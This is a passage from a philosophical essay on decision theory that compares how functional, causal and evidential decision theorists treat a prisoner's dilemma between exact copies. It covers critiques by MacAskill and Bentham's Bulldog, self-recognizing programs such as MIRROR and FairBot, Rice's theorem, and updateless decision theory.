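1. Build a model of the situation with a variable for the output of her decision procedure on her present input. Link this variable to everything that depends on it, which here includes both agents' button presses.
2. Set the variable to "cooperate".
3. Update whatever depends on the variable, so that both agents cooperate in the model. Leave everything else alone.
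4. Work out her expected payoff, which is 2.
5. Return to the original model and do the same for "defect". Both agents now defect, and her payoff is 1.
6. Choose the act with the higher payoff, which is to cooperate.

A causal decision theorist follows almost the same steps but sets a different variable. Let V be the agent's payoff, E its expected value, f her procedure and x her input. Both theorists borrow the "do" notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which do(A = a) means setting the variable A to the value a and updating only what depends on it. In simplified form, they choose the act a that maximizes:

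- for the causal decision theorist: E[V | do(my act = a)]
- for the functional decision theorist: E[V | do(f(x) = a)]

In the causal model, no causal path runs from the agent's button to the copy's, so changing her act does not change the copy's. Soares and Levinstein use the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action" to sum up the difference in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017).

Evidential and functional decision theorists both cooperate with copies, but they act differently in a case much like Leslie's gene. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lesion that makes people love smoking and causes a fatal cancer in 99 percent of those who have it. Only 1 percent of people without it get the cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. On the standard account, an evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional decision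 theorist smokes. The lesion does not compute her decision procedure, so she holds it fixed when she imagines the procedure giving a different output. Leslie's limit follows in the same way, because the double's throw depends on the output of the shared procedure but the genes and the initial state of the universe do not.

Soares and Levinstein also give a case against dominance that some people may find more convincing than the prisoner's dilemma. A traveler learns that Death will come for her tomorrow at the place where he has predicted she will be. She can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. In either city she gets 0 if Death is there and 1,000 if he isn't, because she then lives forever. She can also pay to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there she gets 500, because she can talk with the gods, but if Death is elsewhere she gets −1. Wherever Death is waiting, either city is better than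 Olympus. But Death predicts so well because he in effect runs a copy of her decision procedure, so she will meet him wherever she goes. She can therefore expect 0 in either city and 500 on Olympus.

Soares and Levinstein conclude that she should climb, and that any standard causal decision theory gets the case wrong because it rules out climbing as a dominated option. Evidential decision theorists would climb too, so the case counts against dominance reasoning more than for functional decision theory in particular.

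The procedure's weak point is its second step. If f outputs "defect" on input x, it does so by logical necessity, and supposing that it outputs "cooperate" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* notes that even the theory's inventors admit they have no satisfactory account of counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares call this lack the theory's main disadvantage compared with causal decision theory. They also say that working out, from observation and experiment, which things depend on which functions is perhaps the largest open problem in the field.

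They reply that mathematicians reason about unproved conjectures without trouble, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be impossible. An agent who is still deliberating is in a similar position, because she doesn't yet know what her procedure will output. The comparison is less helpful once she has chosen, because she must then suppose something she knows to be impossible in order to claim that her copy would have defected if she had.

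### A 2026 critique and some replies

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that this gap is fatal. Functional decision theorists have to say what other functions would output if, impossibly, the agent's own function had a different output. There seems to be no fact about this if the other player is her brother, who decides in a merely similar way. The theorists can't appeal to how often the two make the same choice, because they would then be treating a correlation as enough, which is what they object to in evidential decision theory.

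In a footnote, however, Bentham's Bulldog makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs correlate perfectly. Exact copies fall under this exception, so the objection threatens the theory's advice about near copies and leaves its advice about the engineer's two agents intact. (The critique also denies that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm, but the engineer's setup takes that for granted.)

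Another dispute is whether causal decision theorists also have to imagine impossible things. Yudkowsky and Soares say they do, because these theorists picture the agent acting differently while her decision function stays the same. Bentham's Bulldog quotes a reply from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Schwarz says that when he considers what would happen if someone took one box in Newcomb's problem, he imagines her decision function outputting that choice, which isn't impossible.

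If the input is the same in both rooms, two agents can choose differently only if their procedures differ, and then they are not copies. The causal decision theorist's answer therefore avoids impossible mathematics by supposing that the agents are not copies, which removes the fact that made the case interesting.

Bentham's Bulldog also describes two predictors in Newcomb's problem. One checks whether the agent has a gene that goes with taking both boxes 99.9 percent of the time. The other runs a simulation of her that is 99.9 percent accurate and is wrong in exactly the cases where the gene is misleading. They always make the same prediction, so it should not matter which one fills the box. Yet functional decision theorists supposedly take both boxes when the predictor uses the gene and one box when it uses the simulation.

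Defenders of functional decision theory deny that it has this result. If the simulation always agrees with the gene, then a different output from the agent's procedure would change neither the simulation's output nor the gene, so she should take both boxes in both cases. This seems right, and it shows that functional decision theorists need a copy that would still have matched the agent if her procedure had given the other answer, not just one that matches her nearly every time.

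The critique also contains a paradox about twins. Suppose an agent's twin is psychologically identical to her until the game begins, and then defects. If the agent defects too, the two appear to have run the same algorithm, so according to functional decision theory she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, the two evidently ran different algorithms, so she could not affect her twin's choice and should have defected.

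The paradox depends on letting the agent's choice determine whether the two algorithms are the same, but in the engineer's rooms the copying has already determined that. If both agents follow functional decision theory on the same input, neither defects, so a twin who defected either was not following the theory or received a different input. Bentham's Bulldog anticipates the complaint that the case is impossible, and proposes assuming that the agent does not know what her twin did and asking what she has most reason to do given all the facts. But whether or not she knows what her twin did, the facts do not include a mismatch between true copies.

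Other replies are meant to show how an agent could reason about a copy without a general theory of impossible worlds. Suppose one agent sits in a red room and the other in a blue room, and their programs are written in languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. The first agent assumes that her program outputs "cooperate" and works out what follows. If she exchanges "red" and "blue" throughout the computation, every step is still valid, and translating between the two languages never changes what a program does, so she can conclude that the other program also outputs "cooperate". If she assumes instead that her program outputs "defect", she finds that both defect. She compares the two results and cooperates.

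This way of reasoning is attractive because each step is an ordinary deduction and because it lets her connect two programs that are not identical line by line. But one of her two assumptions is logically false, and anything follows from a contradiction, so she has to stop before she derives one. The reply doesn't give a rule for when to stop.

A more modest proposal is that an agent should treat another system's output as depending on hers only if she can construct a mapping between their inputs and outputs, check that it is reliable and gain something by using it. Otherwise she should reason as a causal decision theorist does. The mapping between exact copies is trivial. This proposal doesn't try to say what subjunctive dependence is in general, but an agent in one of the engineer's rooms doesn't need to know that.

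Neither proposal would persuade someone who shares Lewis's view of rationality. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a theory is better if agents who follow it get more of what they want, and in the engineer's rooms two functional decision theorists do get 2 each, while two causal decision theorists get 1 each. Bentham's Bulldog answers that this shows which disposition is good to have, and that a beneficial disposition can still produce an irrational act. So a causal decision theorist could advise the engineer to build agents that cooperate and still think each agent makes a mistake when it presses the button.

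### Atoms and algorithms

Suppose two atoms in separate boxes start with the same position and velocity and are subject to the same forces. In a deterministic world they will move alike from then on, but nobody would say that one atom chooses where the other goes. Some people object that the same is true of two agents who match particle for particle. At the level of particles there are only the laws of motion, and choice belongs to a less detailed description. On this view, saying that an agent chooses for her physical duplicate confuses the two levels.

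The objection is right that moving alike is not a form of control. But people are made of atoms and still make choices, and an agent does not stop making them when someone builds a duplicate of her. Leslie is willing to say that one marble's bounce quasi-causes the similar bounce of another, but adds that such talk would have little interest. Agents are more interesting because they can take the existence of their copies into account and decide differently as a result, whereas an atom's path does not depend on whether there is a similar atom in the next box. The match between an agent and her copy can therefore be a reason for her to do something. Lewis and Leslie disagree about whether it is a good reason.

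Some supporters of cooperation have a different complaint, that the whiteboard story misidentifies what has control. If one algorithm runs in both rooms, the algorithm determines what happens in each, and neither agent controls the other. Suppose two strangers play a simple game and make the same move because they do the same short calculation. That calculation determines both moves, and neither stranger controls the other's. The strangers share only this small piece of reasoning. If each were asked to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, they would draw different things, because a drawing also depends on memory and temperament.

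The agents with the whiteboards are identical in every respect, including what they would draw. Supporters of this view say that "I" therefore refers to both bodies, at least until the two have different experiences. If so, one agent writing on two distant boards is no more mysterious than one agent being in two rooms.

One can object that an agent controls the output of her own algorithm. If she is still making up her mind, and draws on her whole personality to do it, there may be little difference between her and the algorithm. To that extent the argument is about words and doesn't affect which button she should press, though it does matter for Leslie's claim about responsibility. If a shared algorithm determines both murders in the symmetric universe, it is less obvious that each murderer is responsible for the death of the other's victim.

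Saying that "I" refers to both agents also carries a risk. Each of the engineer's agents is supposed to want money only for itself. If an agent comes to think of both bodies as itself, it may cooperate because it now wants the other agent to have the money, rather than because its choice settles what the other agent does.

### When the copy has already cooperated

In the original game, both of these motives lead an agent to cooperate, so an observer can't tell which one she has. To separate them, suppose she learns before choosing that her copy has already pressed "cooperate" and can't take it back. If she was cooperating only to secure a match, she now defects, because the copy's choice is fixed and she gets 3 by defecting but only 2 by cooperating. If she counts the copy's money as her own, she still cooperates, because the total is 4 if she cooperates and 3 if she defects.

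The two agents can still be copies in this version, because the news is an input that only one of them had, and the same procedure can respond differently to different inputs. If each had received a message that the other had already cooperated, their inputs would again be the same, so either both would cooperate or both messages would be false.

A causal decision theorist who wants money only for herself defects with or without the news. One who counts the copy's money as her own cooperates in both cases. Caring about a copy is therefore enough to make someone cooperate, even if she denies that she has any control over it.

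Functional decision theorists are harder to classify. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees the million before she chooses. They think she should still leave the thousand, because the predictor put the million there after predicting what she would do on seeing it. A copy that moves first may be in much the same position as the predictor. If it knows that the other agent will hear of its choice, it will cooperate only if it expects her to cooperate in return, and it can work out whether she will because it has the same procedure. The two agents will get 2 each if their procedure answers cooperation with cooperation, and 1 each if it answers cooperation with defection. A functional decision theorist who cares only about her own money can therefore have reason to cooperate even after she hears what her copy chose. To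 find out whether an agent cares about her copy, the engineer has to keep the copy from knowing that anyone will announce its choice.

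## What it takes for two agents to have the same procedure

The engineer made both agents from one original, so neither has to wonder whether they share a procedure. An agent who meets a possible copy elsewhere would have to find out, and it isn't obvious what she should look for. Even two calculators that always give the same answers may add in different ways.

### Five ways of being the same

Two agents can be alike in any of the following ways, from the strictest to the loosest:

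1. They are physical duplicates, which match particle for particle at some moment.
2. They run the same program text, character for character, perhaps on different machines.
3. They run the same algorithm, meaning that they go through the same steps, even if their programs are in different languages.
4. They are functionally equivalent, so they give the same output for every input.
5. They give the same output for one particular input, such as the one they face now.

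If the machines are deterministic and work properly, each of these guarantees the ones below it but none of the ones above.

Two machines can run the same algorithm without resembling each other physically. Schweizer makes this point about Turing machines, the simple abstract computers that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. One could build the same Turing machine out of many different materials, and the resulting objects would have nothing in common except a structure in which the states of one correspond to the states of another.

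To see how the looser kinds of sameness differ, suppose the engineer changes the amounts from day to day. The "cooperate" button now sends c dollars to the other room and the "defect" button pays d dollars to the agent who presses it, where c and d are whole numbers. Two copies get c each if both cooperate and d each if both defect. Here are three programs that take c and d as their input:

- Subtract: take d away from c. If the result is above 0, cooperate. Otherwise defect.
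- Countdown: keep taking 1 from both numbers until at least one of them is 0. If c is still above 0, cooperate. Otherwise defect.
- Even: if c is an even number, cooperate. Otherwise defect.

| c and d | Subtract | Countdown | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| 3 and 1 | cooperate | cooperate | defect |
| 2 and 5 | defect | defect | cooperate |

Subtract and Countdown agree on every input, because taking 1 from both numbers never changes which is larger. They are still different algorithms, and Countdown needs many more steps when the numbers are large. With a strict time limit, Countdown might fail to answer, and the two would then no longer be equivalent. The algorithm Even agrees with them in the original game, where c is 2 and d is 1, but only by coincidence.

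### Which kind the argument needs

The loosest relation is enough to conclude that two agents will press the same button today. Subtract and Even will both cooperate in the original game, and it doesn't matter that they would choose differently tomorrow.

Matching alone is not enough for cooperation. An agent running Subtract can know that Countdown will match her before she has worked out her own answer, so she can reason that they will both cooperate or both defect. To know that Even will match her, she has to work out Even's answer separately. She then knows that the agent running Even will cooperate, and her own calculation has no bearing on that, so she would expect to get 3 if she defected.

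Functional equivalence is therefore roughly what the argument needs, while physical duplication and identical text are stricter conditions than it needs. This fits the definition of subjunctive dependence, which requires only that two systems compute the same function.

But functional equivalence can also be a coincidence. Suppose there are only ten possible inputs, and someone fills in a table of answers by tossing a coin for each. The table has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching Subtract on all ten. If it does, it is functionally equivalent to Subtract, but we have no reason to think an entry would have been different if Subtract had given a different answer. A table made by recording Subtract's answers would have had a different entry, because its maker would have recorded the different answer.

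Participants in the online discussion *I want to review FDT; are my criticisms legitimate?* disagree about how much a procedure's steps matter. One thinks a good decision theory should recognize two procedures as equivalent even when their algorithms are dissimilar. Another grants that only the correlation matters if the other system is a black box, but doubts that a list of inputs and outputs alone could explain how an agent learns that the correlation exists. In practice, people usually expect two systems to agree on new inputs because they know something about how each one works or where it came from.

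Kocurek asks what an agent should imagine when she supposes that her procedure gives a different answer. Subtract cannot output "defect" when c is 2 and d is 1, since 2 minus 1 is above 0. Kocurek suggests reading "my procedure" as whichever procedure the agent has in the situation she is imagining. On that reading, she supposes that she has a different procedure, which is possible. He thinks this reading suits most people, who can't observe which procedure they follow, better than it suits a program that can read its own code.

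When the other player is a copy, however, she must also imagine the copy with the new procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant of their theory in which agents ask what would happen if they used a different function. They rejected it because, in Newcomb's problem, such an agent would have to imagine the predictor responding as if her actual function behaved like the new one, which is the same impossible supposition as before. The engineer's agents can avoid this by supposing that the engineer started from a different original, which would have given both of them the new procedure.

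### A program that recognizes itself

In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard (1988) asked how a program could tell that it was playing against its equal. He used the same payoffs as the engineer and imagined a tournament of one-shot games in which each program receives the text of its opponent. The idea came from Binmore's suggestion to study players who wear their programs on their foreheads, encoded as numbers.

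A program might try to predict what its opponent will do by simulating it. But if the opponent does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Howard's alternative, which he called MIRROR, cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so it doesn't need to predict anything.

Suppose five copies of MIRROR and five copies of a program that always defects enter the tournament, and each plays every other entrant once. A defector gets 1 point from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A MIRROR gets 2 points from each of the other four MIRRORs and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

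It may seem that no program could contain its own full text for comparison, because the stored text would have to contain another stored text, and so on forever. Howard got around this by writing a program in two halves. The first half consists of instructions, and the second half is a quotation of the first. The instructions tell the computer to use the quotation twice, checking that the opponent's first half matches it and that the opponent's second half is the same passage in quotation marks. Howard's version in the programming language BASIC has 18 lines of instructions, the same 18 lines again as data, and a final "END". (The economist R. P. McAfee had found the same result independently in 1984.)

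Howard suggested that a program could compare only the subroutine each side uses for this game. Two programs could then recognize each other even if they differed in everything else and kept separate records of their past. He offered this in reply to the objection that two identical programs are really one player, and so aren't playing a prisoner's dilemma.

MIRROR's weakness is that it requires an exact match. Howard noted that someone could add a few spaces to one line and update the quotation to produce a program that cooperates with copies of itself but defects against the original. Adding a single comment, a note that the computer ignores, has the same effect. The result would be a population of nearly identical programs that defect against each other because of trivial differences, which Howard thought was "scarcely unknown in the real world".

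A better program could delete comments and spaces before comparing. It could also allow for different names, a different order of steps, or a different programming language. But there are infinitely many ways to rewrite a program without changing what it does, so a test that accounted for all of them would be useful.

### Why no test works for every program

No such test exists. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Functional equivalence to MIRROR is such a property.

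One can see why by imagining a test that could always tell whether two programs are equivalent:

1. Let Always be a program that cooperates whatever its input is.
2. Take any program M, and write a new program N that first runs M and then, if M ever finishes, cooperates.
3. N is equivalent to Always if M finishes, and not otherwise, since N would then never give an answer.
4. So by comparing N with Always, the test would reveal whether M finishes.

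Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the imagined test can't exist either.

The theorem rules out a single method that is right about every pair of programs, but people can still prove that particular pairs are equivalent, as with Subtract and Countdown. They can also try to recognize copies with a cautious test that sometimes returns "don't know". If there are only a few possible inputs and both programs are sure to finish, they can compare the outputs for every input. The theorem doesn't apply to computers with a fixed amount of memory, although checking everything such a machine could do would usually take far too long.

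An agent may also know the other program's history. The engineer's two agents can be confident that they are equivalent without a general test, because they know about the copying. Rice's theorem also gives no reason to doubt that there is a fact about equivalence. N either is or isn't equivalent to Always, even if nobody can find out which.

### Cooperation by proof

Two programs can also cooperate without establishing that they are equivalent. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) describes a program called FairBot that reads its opponent's text and looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as these axioms prove only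 truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. It seems that they might just as well both defect for lack of a proof. LaVictoire and colleagues show that they cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to Löb's theorem, if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can prove S itself. The argument goes as follows:

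1. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.
2. If there is a proof of A, then B is true, because FairBot 2 cooperates when it can prove that FairBot 1 will. In the same way, if there is a proof of B, then A is true.
3. So if there is a proof of "A and B", there is a proof of each part, and "A and B" is true.
4. Peano arithmetic can prove step 3. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B", so both programs cooperate.

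This argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do many that use different axioms. The basic version assumes unlimited computing power, but a program that checks every proof up to some length will also cooperate with itself if the limit is high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent would cooperate with it and another that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For the second proof, it may also assume that Peano arithmetic is free of contradictions. PrudentBot cooperates with itself but defects against the program that always cooperates. FairBot and PrudentBot are therefore not functionally equivalent,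 yet they cooperate with each other.

Cooperation between programs like these doesn't show that an agent chooses for her copies. Each program reads the other's text and responds to it, whereas the engineer's agents only know that they are copies. A causal decision theorist submitting a program could choose MIRROR or FairBot, because her choice would affect what the opposing program did. If both players submit MIRROR, each gets 2, and neither can gain by submitting something else, since the other player's MIRROR would then defect. LaVictoire and colleagues credit Moshe Tennenholtz with pointing out in 2004 that this is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

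Howard even described two programs, P and Q, each of which recognizes and cooperates with the other but not with a copy of itself. They get the benefits of cooperation without being copies of each other.

### What does a physical system compute?

We can compare the text of two programs, but brains have no such text, as far as anyone knows. Even a computer is a physical object whose states someone has to interpret. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is therefore no objective fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm.

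MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same in both places, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. But if people in the foreign land use the sign to mark positive numbers, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. He thinks nothing inside the calculators settles which algorithm the foreign one runs. If the same is true of agents and predictors, functional decision theory's recommendations depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

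One reply to MacAskill is that the two calculators are clearly isomorphic (their outputs correspond one to one), and that this is all an agent needs. Someone who sees 7336 on the ordinary calculator can predict −7336 on the foreign one without deciding what the minus sign means. If a predictor's simulation produces the French for "one box", the agent can translate it. She can work out which features to compare from the decision problem. In the engineer's rooms, for example, one button sends money and the other doesn't, whatever anyone takes the presses to mean.

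I think this is too quick only if "isomorphic" can mean anything one likes, and MacAskill gives a reason to think it might. On most accounts, a physical system computes a function if one can map its states onto the steps of the computation. Many such mappings are possible, so a single system may count as running many algorithms at once. MacAskill imagines that some part of the US economy happens to be isomorphic to an agent's algorithm. When the agent supposes that her algorithm has a different output, she would also have to suppose that the economy is different, although it has nothing to do with her choice.

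Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the critique, agrees that a satisfactory account of computation should not have this result, and that avoiding it is one of the main obstacles to giving such an account. But he thinks we need one anyway. For example, many people believe that whether an organism suffers depends on what computations take place in it, and they too must assume that there are facts about which computations those are.

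The objection is weaker against physical duplicates. Any interpretation of one agent's brain and buttons can also be applied to the other's, and under that shared interpretation the two compute the same function. An arbitrary interpretation can make them look different only by treating matching states differently in the two rooms. Something elsewhere could still match them by accident, but the engineer's agents care only about their own money, and nothing else affects how much they get.

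### Recognizing computations in order to predict

Functional decision theorists also reply that others have to recognize computations too. Someone who types 6288 + 1048 into a calculator predicts what it will display by doing the addition, not by tracking electrons. Even this ordinary prediction about cause and effect relies on knowing that the calculator adds.

A similar need came up in the discussion of *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*. One participant asked about a world made of a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, as in John Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells can form a working computer. Someone replied that to work out the causal effects of her procedure's output, a functional decision theorist would have to notice if one of those computers was running that procedure. The respondent conceded that identifying computations is a deep problem, but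 denied that the account of counterfactuals under discussion had introduced it, since functional decision theorists already faced it.

Demski adds that an agent might detect dependence between copies more easily than their causal independence. He imagines a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself, which always makes the same move it does. The robot could more easily infer that it controls the simulation directly than that the two are running on separate computers.

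These replies show that agents can often recognize computations and have good reason to try, but they don't fully answer MacAskill. A causal decision theorist can treat "the calculator adds" as a convenient summary of physical facts, and in principle she could do without it. A functional decision theorist needs there to be a right answer about whether another system computes an agent's function, because what the agent ought to do depends on it.

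### When a tiny difference changes the advice

MacAskill also objects that functional decision theory draws a sharp line where there is none in nature. Suppose a physical process both inclines people to take one box in Newcomb's problem and puts the million in the opaque box. If the process is something like a gene, the theory recommends taking both boxes, because the correlation is merely statistical. But if the process gradually changes into a full predictor that models the agent's reasoning, the theory must at some point switch to recommending one box. MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could reverse the recommendation.

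Defenders of the theory answer that it matters only whether a process computes the same function as the agent, not how closely it resembles the agent. This still leaves a sharp cutoff, now between processes that compute the function and those that don't. Another reply is that good advice often changes abruptly. If one of two hotels slowly raises its price, a small increase will at some point make a traveler switch to the other.

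But when the traveler switches, the two hotels are about equally good, so little depends on where the line falls. In MacAskill's sequence, an agent just short of the line thinks taking both boxes is better by $1,000. Just past it, with a predictor that is almost never wrong, she thinks taking one box is better by nearly $1 million. The comparison with hotels works only if the value of each option also changes gradually in MacAskill's sequence.

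A participant in the discussion of functional equivalence suggested that the advantage of cooperating can change gradually if the agent is unsure whether the other system computes her function. In the engineer's original game, suppose she gives probability q to the other agent computing the same function, and otherwise treats its choice as independent of hers. Compared with defecting, she gains 1 by cooperating if the functions are the same and loses 1 if they are not, so the expected advantage of cooperating is 2q − 1. She switches when q is one half, where both options are equally good. This avoids the jump MacAskill describes for agents with limited knowledge, but an agent who knew every physical detail would still face it, unless computing the same function is itself a matter of degree.

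### Defining dependence by the choice of source code

One defender of functional decision theory has proposed a definition that doesn't require identifying which function a system computes. It uses a hypothetical case in which someone chooses the agent's source code, the text of her program. A prediction depends on the agent to the extent that it relies on correlations this choice could not break.

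Suppose that 99 percent of brown-eyed people take one box and 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both. A predictor who looks only at eye color will almost always be right. But a designer could give a brown-eyed agent a program that takes both boxes, and the predictor would still put in the million, so the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's program. If the predictor runs the program instead, the prediction will depend on which program the designer picks. The same is true if the predictor has only watched the agent play a hundred earlier games, since the program produced those choices too.

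Critics reply that Yudkowsky and Soares's definition already covers the hundred games. The agent's procedure produced each of her earlier choices, and those choices caused the prediction. The new definition also applies only to predictions, although two systems can depend on the same function even when neither predicts the other. And people don't choose their own source code. If an agent did choose hers, she would have to use some earlier code, and one could ask who chose that. Some defenders say that an agent chooses her code only in the sense that, if she cooperates, her code will have been the kind that cooperates. But then choosing the code is no different from choosing the act, and the definition no longer provides an independent test.

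Whether the definition makes two copies' choices dependent depends on when the imagined choice of program takes place. If the engineer chooses the program before copying the agent, both agents get it and their actions match whichever program it is, so their choices are dependent. If the engineer rewrites one agent's program after the copying, their actions can differ, so their choices are independent. Causal decision theorists already favor imagining a change in only one room, and the definition gives them no reason to change their approach.

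## Acting alike in the same circumstances, and acting alike in fact

Two agents who give the same output for every input can still act differently if they receive different inputs. Suppose the engineer copies an agent that cooperates only if it knows that the other player is a copy. The engineer tells the first copy who is in the other room but forgets to tell the second. The first cooperates and gets nothing, while the second defects and gets 3.

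Functional equivalence is therefore a claim about what the two agents would do if they had the same input. They act alike in fact only if f(x₁) = g(x₂), where f and g are their procedures and x₁ and x₂ are the inputs they actually receive. This follows from equivalence if the inputs are the same or differ only in ways that don't change the output.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Two decision problems* (2008), a handout for a philosophy course, describes a double who almost always chooses as the reader does "when faced with similar choices, with corresponding beliefs and values". The word "corresponding" matters because even in identical rooms each agent thinks of itself as "me" and of the other as "my copy", so their beliefs match only when the roles are swapped.

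Matching acts also do not prove a shared procedure. Leslie imagines two people who each swallow twenty aspirins, one because he thinks they will cure him and the other because he hopes they will kill him. If both learned that aspirin was no use for the first man's illness, he would stop and the second would carry on. Leslie thinks any impression that one man's act guarantees the other's is an illusion, and that nobody should base a decision on it.

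Leslie also describes an intermediate case. If he struggles out of bed to vote Democrat, other people who resemble him will get up to vote too, but some of them are Republicans and will vote the other way. They may all follow the rule "vote for my party if it is worth the trouble", with a different party as the input. His getting up is therefore good evidence about whether they get up, but poor evidence about how they vote. He finds this disappointing, though he expects his fellow Democrats to resemble him more closely than the Republicans do.

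An agent deciding whether to cooperate needs the conditional claim, and she can lose money by confusing it with the factual one. *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* describes a game in which two players get 10 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Player 1 is going to choose A. In one version, Player 2 hears that they will inevitably decide alike, and in the other, that Player 1 will choose A. She chooses A in both versions, but when she compares her options, she lets Player 1's choice vary with her own after the first message and holds it fixed after the second. Since only the message differs, the post concludes that such comparisons depend on what an agent knows, not on the physical state of the world.

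In a prisoner's dilemma, the two messages would lead her to act differently, since only the message that both players will decide alike gives her a reason to cooperate. But suppose the other player is a stranger who always cooperates. If she believes that message and cooperates, it will be true, but she will have given up a dollar for nothing, because the stranger would have cooperated anyway. A copy's choice would have matched hers whichever button she pressed.

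### Which differences in input matter

Now suppose the engineer paints one room red and the other blue, and each agent knows both colors. Their inputs are no longer the same. Whether they still act alike depends on how their shared procedure uses the color. Here are three possible rules:

- If the other player is a copy, cooperate.
- If the other room is a different color from mine, defect.
- If my room is red, cooperate. If it is blue, defect.

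Agents with the first rule both cooperate, because it ignores color. Agents with the second rule use the color, but both defect. Only the third rule makes the two agents act differently. The second rule doesn't because it treats red and blue alike, so nobody would act differently if the engineer swapped the paint. An agent who thinks "my copy is in a red room, so we are not in the same situation, so I may as well defect" will therefore probably still act as her copy does, because her copy is probably having the same thought about the blue room.

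One can't tell whether a difference matters just by looking at the difference. The color of a wall seems trivial, but some procedures depend on it. To find out whether hers does, the agent in the blue room has to know what she would have done in the red one. A program might check by running itself on the other input. A person can only guess, and she may be unaware of what the color does to her mood. (Memories are harder still to classify, since they can alter a procedure as well as supply its input.)

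In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers two copies, one wearing a blue hat and the other a red hat. The hats may be enough to stop one copy from writing exactly what she likes on the other's whiteboard, but he thinks it very plausible that their choices of button will remain strongly correlated. He is less sure when only one copy sees a light indicating that the other has already chosen. People who see such a light tend to start thinking that the other's choice is settled and that they might as well defect, so this difference in input bears directly on the decision.

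Carlsmith also points out that the stakes can affect how closely copies' choices match. If two slightly different copies played with toy money and chose on a whim, small differences in psychology might soon lead them to choose differently. With real money at stake, both might focus on the same few considerations. He thinks the correlation that matters is the one under the real incentives.

A procedure may even have developed to filter out small differences in circumstances. Leslie suggests that a school of fish might do better if every fish ignored disturbances below some threshold and fled from those above it. The fish would then all flee together, even though no two receive quite the same signal. But when the signal is close to the threshold, a tiny difference can make one fish flee and another stay.

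*Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a reply to Carlsmith's essay, argues that people who cooperate need to share only the part of the mind that makes the decision, so most differences between them would be harmless. This is plausible for someone who works through the payoffs and acts on the conclusion, but less helpful for someone who isn't sure which part of her mind is making the decision.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

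An agent can decide in advance what to do for each possible input, rather than hope that a difference in input won't matter. Such a complete plan is called a policy. The computer engineer Wei Dai came to this idea through a flaw in his own updateless decision theory. The theory is "updateless" because an agent who follows it asks what would have seemed best before she observed anything, not just what is best in the situation she finds herself in.

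Dai imagines that someone tells an agent she has just been copied. The copies are numbered 1 and 2, and she is number 1. Each must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options, and neither gets anything if they choose the same one.

In the first version of Dai's theory, UDT1, an agent takes her input and looks for the best output. She gets into trouble as follows:

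1. She considers choosing A, and has to work out what copy 2 would then do.
2. Suppose that if she chooses A, so does copy 2. By symmetry, if she chooses B, copy 2 chooses B. Both options are then worth nothing.
3. Suppose instead that if she chooses A, copy 2 chooses B. By symmetry, if she chooses B, copy 2 chooses A. Both options are then worth $10, so she is indifferent and might as well choose A.
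4. Copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

In the corrected version, UDT1.1, the agent puts her number aside at first and compares the four possible policies.

| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for either number | A | A | $0 |
| B for either number | B | B | $0 |
| A for 1, B for 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B for 1, A for 2 | B | A | $10 |

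The last two policies are equally good, but the copies have the same procedure, so they break the tie in the same way. If both pick the third policy, copy 1 looks up her number and chooses A, and copy 2 looks up hers and chooses B. Their one choice of policy leads to two different acts. Without the numbers, no fixed policy could have made them act differently.

*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives a formula for each version. E is a complete course of events, U(E) is its value to the agent, and M is the probability the agent gives to E, supposing that she acts in a certain way.

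- UDT1: on input X, choose the output Y with the highest sum of M(X, Y, E) × U(E) over all E.
- UDT1.1: choose the policy f with the highest sum of M(f, E) × U(E) over all E, and then output f(X).

The input X appears in the first sum but not in the second, so copies with different inputs may do different calculations under UDT1. Under UDT1.1 they do the same calculation and use their inputs only at the end.

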